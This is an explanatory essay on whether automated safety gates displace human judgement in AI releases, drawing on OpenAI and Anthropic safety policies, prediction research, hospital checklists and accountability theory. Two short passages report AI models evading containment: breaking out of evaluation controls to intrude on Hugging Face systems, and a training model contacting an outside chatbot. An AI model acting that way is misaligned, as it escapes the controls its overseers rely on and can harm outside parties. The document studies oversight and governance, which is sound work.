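# When automated safety gates replace judgement in AI deployment decisions

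## What a safety gate is and how it enters a release decision

A safety gate is a step in a release process that stops a new version of an AI model unless the version meets a stated condition, usually a score on an evaluation, which is a fixed set of tests. The developer runs the evaluation on the model, and software counts the results. The release goes ahead only if the score reaches the threshold, a number that somebody chose beforehand.

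Automated safety gates appeal to companies that build products on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a written prompt. These companies change their products too often to hold a meeting about every change. A gate returns a result in minutes, and the result doesn't depend on who is on duty.

### From software tests to model tests

The idea of a safety gate comes from a software engineering practice called continuous integration, or CI. Many programmers work on a large program, each editing a private copy and then merging the changes into a shared one. A change that works alone can break a colleague's code, and teams that seldom merged found these problems late, when nobody remembered who had changed what. Under CI, programmers merge small changes often. For every proposed change, a server rebuilds the program, runs hundreds or thousands of small automated tests,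 and blocks the merge if a test fails. The programmer then fixes the change and resubmits it, and on most days no senior person reviews any of this.

A typical software test has one right answer. A function that adds 8 per cent sales tax to a price of 100 must return 108 every time, and any other result is a bug. One failure among thousands of tests is therefore enough to block a change, and nobody has to decide how many failures are tolerable.

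That arrangement doesn't work well for language models. The same prompt can produce different replies on two runs, several different replies may be acceptable, and even a good model will get some prompts in a hard set wrong. Requiring zero failures would block nearly every version. So teams that use continuous integration for models replace the implicit 100 per cent threshold of ordinary software with an explicit threshold for the pass rate.

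The evaluation starts when somebody changes the system, for example by training a new model or rewording the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A script sends every test prompt to the new version and stores the replies, and a scorer marks each reply as a pass or a fail. The scorer may be a simple text match or a person, but it is often an LLM judge, which is a second language model with instructions for marking the first one's answers. The script then calculates the pass rate, compares it with the threshold, and signals success or failure to the release software, which either moves the version on towards customers or halts.

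### A small example and the choices inside it

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot and tests each new version on 200 prompts about medicines. The gate blocks the release if fewer than 95 per cent of the replies are acceptable. A version with 189 acceptable replies scores 94.5 per cent and is blocked, although 190 would have been enough.

The arithmetic is correct, but the score depends on decisions people made earlier that aren't visible in it, such as the choice of prompts. If 20 of the 200 prompts concern doses for children and all eleven failures are among them, the version answers every adult question properly but fails more than half of the questions about children. Once the team fixes one reply, the score rises to 190 out of 200 and the gate opens, even though the version still gets ten of the 20 children's questions wrong. A separate threshold for that group would have kept the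 gate shut, but someone would have had to think of it in advance.

How to score the replies is also a decision. If a pharmacist rereads the eleven failures and decides that two were sensible replies, the score rises to 95.5 per cent and the model passes without any change to its replies. When an LLM judge scores the replies, its instructions are part of the gate, just as the threshold is.

The team may have chosen the 95 per cent threshold by working back from the harm a wrong answer does, or it may have liked a round number. It could also have compared the new version with the one already in service. If the old version scored 97.5 per cent, a new one at 95.5 passes the fixed threshold but fails a net four more of the 200 prompts, which engineers call a regression. The failure rate on 200 prompts can also differ from the model's real failure rate, and how much it can differ is a separate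 statistical question.

The last choice is who may override the gate. An override is a person's decision to go against the gate's result, whether that result was a fail or a pass. A manager may release the chatbot at 94.5 per cent because the failures look trivial or the launch date matters. Or the gate may pass the version at 95 per cent, and a pharmacist who has read the children's replies may hold it back anyway. The pharmacist's position is harder, though discussions of overrides tend to focus on the manager. Release software normally lets someone force a blocked version through, and tends to record who did it. To hold back a version that has passed, somebody must look for a problem the test did not find, then interrupt a release that would otherwise go ahead without them.

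### What a gate is not

Several safety tools look like gates, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if nobody acts. With a gate, a version that has no passing result does not advance towards release.

A checklist that people read aloud works differently from an automated gate. In an operating theatre, a nurse may read out the patient's name, the site of the operation and known allergies before the first incision, and the team members answer. Nothing physically prevents the surgeon from starting early, and any benefit comes from the people who speak and listen. An automated gate needs no conversation, so hospital findings about people talking to each other may not hold for a server that compares two numbers.

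A monitoring dashboard displays measurements, mostly of a system already in use, such as the share of conversations that users report. If nobody looks at it, the system keeps running. An advisory score is a test result given to the person making the decision, who chooses how much weight to give it. The same evaluation can serve in all these roles. Our pharmacy's 94.5 per cent is a gate result if it makes the release software halt, and an advisory score if it goes to a manager who then decides.

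### The decision process at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three fields of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two levels in each, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

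OpenAI's test works in the opposite direction from the pharmacy's. It measures dangerous skill, so a high score counts against release, and a model that does poorly on a test of cyberattacks passes the gate easily.

The process starts with automated tests that OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a variant that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

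Slower "deep dives" can follow to check whether the automated tests measured the right thing. Human experts try to make the model do harm, outside organisations run their own assessments, or researchers carry out laboratory studies in biology.

Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can recommend a deep dive. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards are in place to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards,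 or find them insufficient and propose others.

The group only makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The automated evaluations in this process are advisory scores, because a high score does not block a release if nobody acts on it. The gate is the procedure around them, which bars the release of a covered model until it has been through the evaluations and the group has received its report. A score above the indicative threshold leads people to debate what it means, whereas a score below it allows the group to conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Since a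 low score can end the inquiry, it is the first place to look for automation displacing judgement.

OpenAI applies the process to every frontier model it plans to release, but to incremental updates only where capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly, so some models never go through it. The company also expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones and need little new stress-testing.

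The safeguards half of the process is less strictly specified in writing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from outside the company, objected that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, and so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is largely fair, because OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but publishes no values. The governing standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and people decide what is sufficient.

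### Speed and judgement

OpenAI said it was automating evaluations because new methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of version 2, describes a growing set of automated evaluations "that can keep up with this faster cadence". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter than in 2023, when it released GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

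Under the same framework, the finding on a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how sound the tests are. The two aims are compatible, but automated tests save time for the people who run tests, not for the members of the advisory group, who must read a report for every covered model. The number of reports grows with the number of releases.

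In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that evaluations over a few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for an unreleased model named Astra. The announcement gave no score or numerical threshold, and the Critical level is itself defined in words. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Somebody had to judge what the test results meant, and here they judged cautiously. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, reported further evidence and placed the model at the Critical level, the first the company had put there.

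### What has changed since version 2

Version 2 appears to be still in force in late 2026, with a good deal of new procedure around it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) stated at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has much the same decision process, including holistic judgment, but adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold merely because it could not show otherwise. The September post on Astra also applied the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

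The pressure for change came from an accident that no release gate could have prevented. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on it because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

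The headline's "rewriting" slightly overstates what the company did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and announced new rules for training. Automated detectors now monitor the more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to a gate in the strict sense, since doubt counts as a reason to stop, but it still relies on people to stop the activity. In late September, OpenAI went further and argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases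 for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases, which are written arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough, as a goal to work towards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest description of the new arrangement. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. Before a model enters the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. Before employees may use a model outside its isolated environment, testers check how it behaves and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

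The gates have multiplied and moved earlier, and they now require evidence about a model's conduct as well as its skill. As OpenAI has described them, none replaces the people who decide with a fixed number. Faster detection also does not guarantee a fast decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for about another two and a half hours. If the alarm had the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause after 30 minutes.

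*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind the framework in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Do safety gates make people examine a model more closely before they release it, or do they let people stop examining it and taking responsibility for the consequences because it has passed its tests?

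## The case for fixed rules over case-by-case judgement

Supporters of binding gates would answer that close examination is worth less than it seems, because the people doing it usually want to launch and, under pressure, will find reasons to. A rule fixed beforehand stays the same whatever reasons they find. Supporters add that the rule measures something that matters, and conclude that, over many releases, following it leads to better decisions than case-by-case judgement.

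Case-by-case judgement can favour launching even when the manager is honest. A manager whose chatbot scores 94.5 per cent and is due to launch on Thursday can read through the eleven failures and sincerely conclude that most are trivial. But the manager is unlikely to reread the 189 passes to check whether any were wrong.

### Formulas against experts

The best evidence on rules and judgement comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the person's file, perhaps interviews them, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, someone enters numbers from the file into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable comparisons, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and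 in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

In one comparison, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota from two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score. University counsellors, most of them with doctorates, did no better than the clerk, even though they had the same two numbers plus an interview, several more tests and an eight-page form filled in by the student.

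Meehl thought it too early for a general law, since nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness. The evidence has since broadened. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and most of the others were close to a tie. This modest advantage is enough for supporters of gates, because even a formula that only ties with the experts is cheaper and faster, and gives the same answer on launch day as on any other day.

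In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

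Even a crude formula can predict better than case-by-case judgement. At the University of Oregon, Dawes took three facts about 111 graduate students (an exam score, college grades and how selective the college was), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weight. The total correlated 0.48 with the ratings teachers later gave the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the teachers' ratings, though that figure is based on only 23 of the students.

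Dawes also reports a result that bears more directly on the claim that rules help by staying fixed. Eighty students at the University of Illinois acted as judges, predicting other students' grades from ten measures. Researchers then built a formula for each judge that imitated how that judge had weighed the measures. Each formula predicted the real grades better than the judge it imitated, probably because it applied the same weights every time, while the judge's weights varied from case to case. Formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, provided that each measure counted in the right direction, so the judges' particular weights added little.

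These studies show that expert judgement is erratic, but not that it leans towards release, since none of the experts had a product to launch. The research also supports using scores more than it supports any particular pass mark. Critics told Dawes that a correlation ignores the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. He replied that most such decisions pick the best from a set, so what matters is a good ranking. That works for graduate admissions, where a department has a fixed number of places, but a release gate judges one version at a time, and a good ranking of versions doesn't tell anyone where to put the threshold.

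### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that judgement should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but we should override it here because the injury is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him from going. The equivalent for a gate might be an engineer discovering, after a version has passed, that the test questions had leaked into its training data.

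Supporters of fixed rules argue that people are too quick to see reasons for an exception, which is their reply to the objection that every release has some special circumstance. In a study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When they knew a formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to do slightly worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline significant.

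Much stronger evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges chose their overrides no better than at random. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share to release.

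The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it left out, such as drug problems. So real broken-leg cases do occur, and some people can recognise them, but an employer can't easily tell who those people are. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, and the researchers could identify them only by comparing several years of decisions and outcomes. An AI company that makes a few major releases a year, and has serious failures even less often, has no such record of its managers.

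The bail research is also the closest thing here to a test of how pressure affects judgement. After weaker judges heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the defendants who came next, with the release rate falling by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

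Here the pressure pushed judges towards following the algorithm, presumably because detention was the politically safe choice. In AI deployment, pressure to launch pushes people away from following a safety score. People who are free to ignore a score will probably follow it only when it suits them, which is a good argument for making it binding.

### Steps that experts leave out

In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande borrows a distinction from the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre between failing because nobody knows enough and failing because people don't apply what they know. Gawande argues that medicine now involves so many steps that much avoidable harm comes from skilled people leaving one out. Sometimes they forget a step under strain, or skip it knowingly because skipping it has never caused trouble before.

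His best-known example comes from Johns Hopkins Hospital, where the physician Peter Pronovost asked nurses to watch doctors insert central lines (tubes that run into a large vein). With more than a third of patients, the doctors missed at least one of five familiar steps for preventing infection.

Gawande's argument for checklists supports gates even where nobody is pushing for a launch. A team may know that it should test its chatbot on children's doses and still forget in a busy week. A server runs the test every time, but only if somebody thought to write it. The argument gives less support to taking people out of the decision, since Gawande's checklists leave it with the surgical team and are partly meant to get its members talking. Whether such checklists improve patients' outcomes has to be judged from the trials.

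### What software teams report about approval

Software companies have some experience of the alternative to a gate, where a senior person or a committee approves each change. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google, surveys people who build and run software about how often their team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure.

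*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams needing outside approval, for example from a manager or a change advisory board, released less often, took longer over each change and recovered more slowly. Their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures.

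Surveys like these can't show that approval boards are useless. The same person typically reports both the approval process and the results, so somebody who resents the board may remember both unfavourably. Outages may also lead to boards rather than the reverse, since a company that has had bad outages is more likely to set one up. Some industries, such as banking, may have both more boards and older, more fragile systems. If boards tend to appear where changes are riskier, equal failure rates could mean that they help.

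DORA also compared outside approvers with colleagues, which is not quite the comparison that matters for gates. It favours review by colleagues, backed up by automated tests. That is evidence against having a distant committee sign off on work it barely knows, but not against having a pharmacist read the children's replies. A wrong dose also might not show up in DORA's failure rate, which covers changes that break a service or need urgent repair.

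### Deciding before the result is known

People can also agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach to AI policy and now works at Anthropic, made this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready.

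Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer's commitment might apply once the model gives someone with $50,000, six months and no deep expertise more than a 10 per cent chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

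People who think this capability is close can support the commitment because they expect it to bring in safeguards soon, and people who think it is decades away can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing. Once a model has the capability, supporting the commitment would require the second group to accept a delay to an actual product.

Dawes describes a small success for settling the criteria first. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing over which bullet its police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet, then had ballistics experts rate the candidates on those points. Giving the points equal weight led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

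The weak point of a voluntary commitment is that whoever made it can change it. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky conceded that he did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he suggested an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to pull ahead.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

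The revision caused a bitter argument under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about it on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic employees had told one commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that it had never been a commitment if the leadership could rewrite it whenever they no longer wanted to pause. Karnofsky answered that his writing had always looked to government action and had generally discussed escape clauses. Both can be right, but the commenter's point weakens the case for gates more. A fixed rule can restrain the manager with the Thursday launch, but it can restrain the executives who own it only if a law or an outside body holds them to it.

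Supporters can fairly say the rule did some good while it lasted. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies. This is the company's own account, but the stricter safeguards did come into force in May 2025. Because the rule was explicit, critics could also point to it when the company abandoned it, which they could not have done with a series of private decisions.

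### Whether the gate measures what matters

All of this helps only if the gate's score predicts the harm. The researchers whose studies Meehl reviewed could check their formulas, because they eventually learned which students got good grades and which prisoners reoffended. They would have noticed if a formula predicted nothing. The developer of a gate against catastrophic misuse has no such record, and getting one would require catastrophes to happen.

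Dawes thought formulas could still be useful when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people choose sensible measures and know whether a higher value on each is better or worse. A department can't wait 20 years to see who flourishes, but it can be fairly sure that past accomplishment is a good sign. For a safety gate, this means that a model with a better score must also be safer. That condition can easily fail, as with the pharmacy's chatbot, which passes at 190 out of 200 while getting half of the children's questions wrong. A version that scored 188 with its errors spread evenly might well do less harm.

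Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. Anthropic says that in such cases it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. People made that decision because the test results could not settle it. A fixed pass mark on the quick biology tests would have given a definite answer for every new model, but that answer would have been weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

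## The case that gates displace judgement and responsibility

Critics worry that a gate can give a definite answer based on weak evidence, and that people tend to stop investigating once they have one. Their case draws on research into auditing, hospital checklists and responsibility in large organisations. Little of that research is about AI, so each argument needs some adapting before it applies to a release gate.

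### Making work easy to check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power attributed the spread of auditing beyond company accounts to political demands for accountability and control. People who want assurance about a hospital or a school can rarely watch the work, so they ask for records of it, and managers formalise the work until an auditor can check it. Auditing also changes what these organisations value, and work that leaves a good record gains priority over work that doesn't. Eventually, people accept evidence that somebody checked the work in place of evidence that the work is good.

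Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may reorganise their work around the audit, which he called colonisation. Or they may satisfy the auditor and carry on the real work separately, which sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out that idea in 1977, describing how an organisation adopts a formal procedure because outsiders expect one, then keeps it apart from daily work so that it doesn't get in the way.

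Colonisation and decoupling could both happen at the online pharmacy. Under colonisation, the engineers would spend their time on the 200 test prompts because that raises the score, and nobody would check how the chatbot responds when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds. Decoupling is harder because the gate does stop the release, but the company could gate its releases on tests that no version has failed for a year and settle the difficult questions in a private chat.

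A BMJ viewpoint quoted in Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016) warned hospitals against measuring safety by checklist compliance, because high compliance "is no guarantee that the task is well-executed". At worst, a nurse can tick a box for a step that nobody took. An automated gate normally prevents this crudest failure, because it has to run the tests before it can report a score.

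Supporters of gates can reasonably reply to Power's argument about colonisation that, if a higher score really means a safer model, engineers who work only to raise the score are doing what everyone wants. The argument is therefore strongest for tests whose scores are only weakly linked to safety, such as Anthropic's quick biology tests. Power also describes a tendency without estimating how common it is.

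Earlier accounts held that organisations adopt checks of doubtful value because the checks bring legitimacy, but they were worse at explaining why the checks multiply despite years of criticism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power suggested that the audit trail itself shapes the habits of the people who keep it.

### What the Michigan checklist left out

Peter Pronovost, the physician who had nurses watch doctors insert central lines, helped run the Keystone project, a much larger effort to reduce central-line infections in 103 Michigan intensive care units. Nichols reports in *Reality Check for Checklists* that infections fell by up to 66 per cent over 18 months, saving an estimated 1,500 lives or more. The press credited a simple five-step checklist.

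Pronovost and his colleague Christine Goeschel then disputed this flattering account of their own work in *Reality check for checklists* (The Lancet, 2009), written with the social scientists Bosk and Dixon-Woods. The paper described Keystone as a complex effort to change how hospitals work. The organisers recruited advocates inside each hospital, secured resources from its administrators, shifted power relations and gave the units feedback on their results. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, every team included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse, and team leaders received coaching and attended state-wide meetings twice a year.

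Bosk and colleagues argue that outsiders notice the checklist because it is the simplest part of a safety programme, and then copy only that. They thought a checklist would achieve little on its own and could do harm, because in their view the greatest threat to safety is the complacency of an organisation that believes it has solved a problem. An AI company could make the same mistake by copying a rival's evaluation and threshold without hiring anyone to read the failures.

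*Explaining Matching Michigan* notes that the original study could not establish that the programme caused the improvement, although later controlled research suggested that the effect was probably real. In one randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The warning about the list is plausible and comes from people who knew the project well. But none of these studies tested the list alone, so they don't show how much it contributed.

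A gate would not need some of what Keystone needed. Bosk told Nichols that the study was really about how to win over people with a long history of resisting checklists, and a server runs its checks without being persuaded. Pronovost said in Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* that checklists make the minimum expectations clear as well as reminding people of steps, and a gate's threshold also makes those expectations clear.

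Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010) quotes the Lancet article's three requirements for safer care: simplify what people must do, measure outcomes and report them back, and improve the culture. A gate meets the first, but the other two are harder to automate. A gate measures a model before release, so it provides no information about what happens to users afterwards. On culture, Bosk's rule of thumb was that anything that gets people talking about how they work is probably good, and anything that makes the work mechanical is bad. He thought checklists could have either effect. A gate that runs without any conversation seems more likely to make the work mechanical, but experiments on attention are needed to show whether people become complacent.

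### Many hands, crumple zones and sinks

The remaining argument is about who must explain a decision and bear some consequence if the explanation is poor. Critics use three ideas that are easy to confuse.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or everyone collectively, and proposed judging each person separately.

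Thompson's later restatement, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), gives two tests: whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they could have done otherwise. A person who acted in ignorance or under compulsion fails the second test. Thompson accepts few of the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too. Ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. People who say "I had no choice" usually had other choices, but unpleasant ones.

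A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank. The operators were misled by a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and switched off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Yet the designers had left out the gauge, and the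 managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Supporters of automatic rules can use the same case, because the emergency pumps had started correctly and people overrode them. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies defines an accountability sink as a system that hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedure, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his more exact condition that the system must prevent the feedback of a person affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. Davies's "fundamental law" is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

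The blog 250bpm quotes an example from Davies. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without import papers. Staff followed a government order and put them through an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, later said that its employees had been "formally correct" to obey but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague hope that the people in the shed would disobey. Nobody can realistically expect a person to follow orders 99 per cent of the time, he says, and then act independently the hundredth time.

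In the problem of many hands, several parties could plausibly be blamed, and none of them deserves all of the blame. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on one person who deserves little of it. An accountability sink is mainly a problem for people with complaints, because those who suffer can't reach anyone with the power to change the decision, even if an investigator could later work out who made it.

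### A chatbot that passed every gate

Suppose the pharmacy releases the version that scored 190 out of 200. It passed every gate, although 10 of its 20 replies about children's doses were wrong. Over the next month, several parents follow its advice and give their children too much medicine. Who is responsible for those overdoses?

The test author can fairly answer the charge of overlooking children by pointing out that the tests found the ten bad replies. But the author combined all 200 prompts into a single total, which hid the problem, and could have reported the children's results separately. By Thompson's criteria, the author is a partial cause, and is more to blame if they knew that nobody would look past the total.

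The person who set the threshold chose 95 per cent two years ago because it was a round number, and has since left the company. Anyone choosing a single figure for all the prompts could have foreseen that the errors might cluster. Having assumed that somebody else would read the failures is a weak excuse, because everyone involved could say the same.

The release manager saw a green tick and a score of 95 per cent. If the ten failures were one click away and reading them was part of the job, the manager had real control and should explain why they didn't look. But perhaps the screen showed only the total, and the company judged managers on how quickly they released versions that had passed. The manager would then have had formal authority to hold the version back, but little chance of knowing that they should. Their position would be much like that of the safety driver Elish mentions, who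 sat in a self-driving Uber to take over in an emergency and faced possible criminal charges after the car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

The executive approved the release process and can truthfully claim not to have known about the children's prompts. Thompson would not accept this as an excuse, because an executive who rewards fast releases and bases them on a single number should expect this kind of mistake, even without foreseeing this one. Thompson also holds people responsible for leaving a faulty structure in place when they have the knowledge and power to change it. The executive could have required a separate threshold for children or named someone to read the failures. By both Davies's law and Thompson's tests, the executive is therefore the most answerable of the four. Ignorance is a partial excuse for a first accident that nobody had warned about, but it would not excuse a second.

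Even if each of them accepts a fair share of the blame, those shares may not account for all of the harm. Thompson concedes this and proposes appointing particular people in advance to monitor the structure and answer for its faults. They need to be independent of the people they oversee but know the organisation well, and he admits that these requirements are in tension. At the pharmacy, an overseer from the launch team would know the chatbot but want it released, while an outsider might not know to read the children's replies.

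The pharmacy has an accountability sink if the parents' complaints go to a support agent who can only apologise and offer a refund, because the next version will be tested on the same 200 prompts and pass again. Staff can prevent this by turning each complaint into a new test prompt within a week, even if the company never disciplines anyone.

### The record a gate leaves

Responsibility can be just as hard to trace when people rely on unrecorded judgement. Suppose the pharmacy had no gate, and five colleagues tried the chatbot for an afternoon and agreed that it seemed fine. After the accidents, each of them remembers having had doubts, and nobody can establish what they asked the chatbot. With a gate that keeps proper logs, an investigator can look up the version, the prompts, the ten bad replies, the threshold and the name of whoever last changed it.

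Thompson's own work supports this reply. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals in its report, which used phrases such as "Information was not shared". Anyone trying to prevent a repeat could not tell from such phrases whose job needed to change, and a log with names in it would help them do so.

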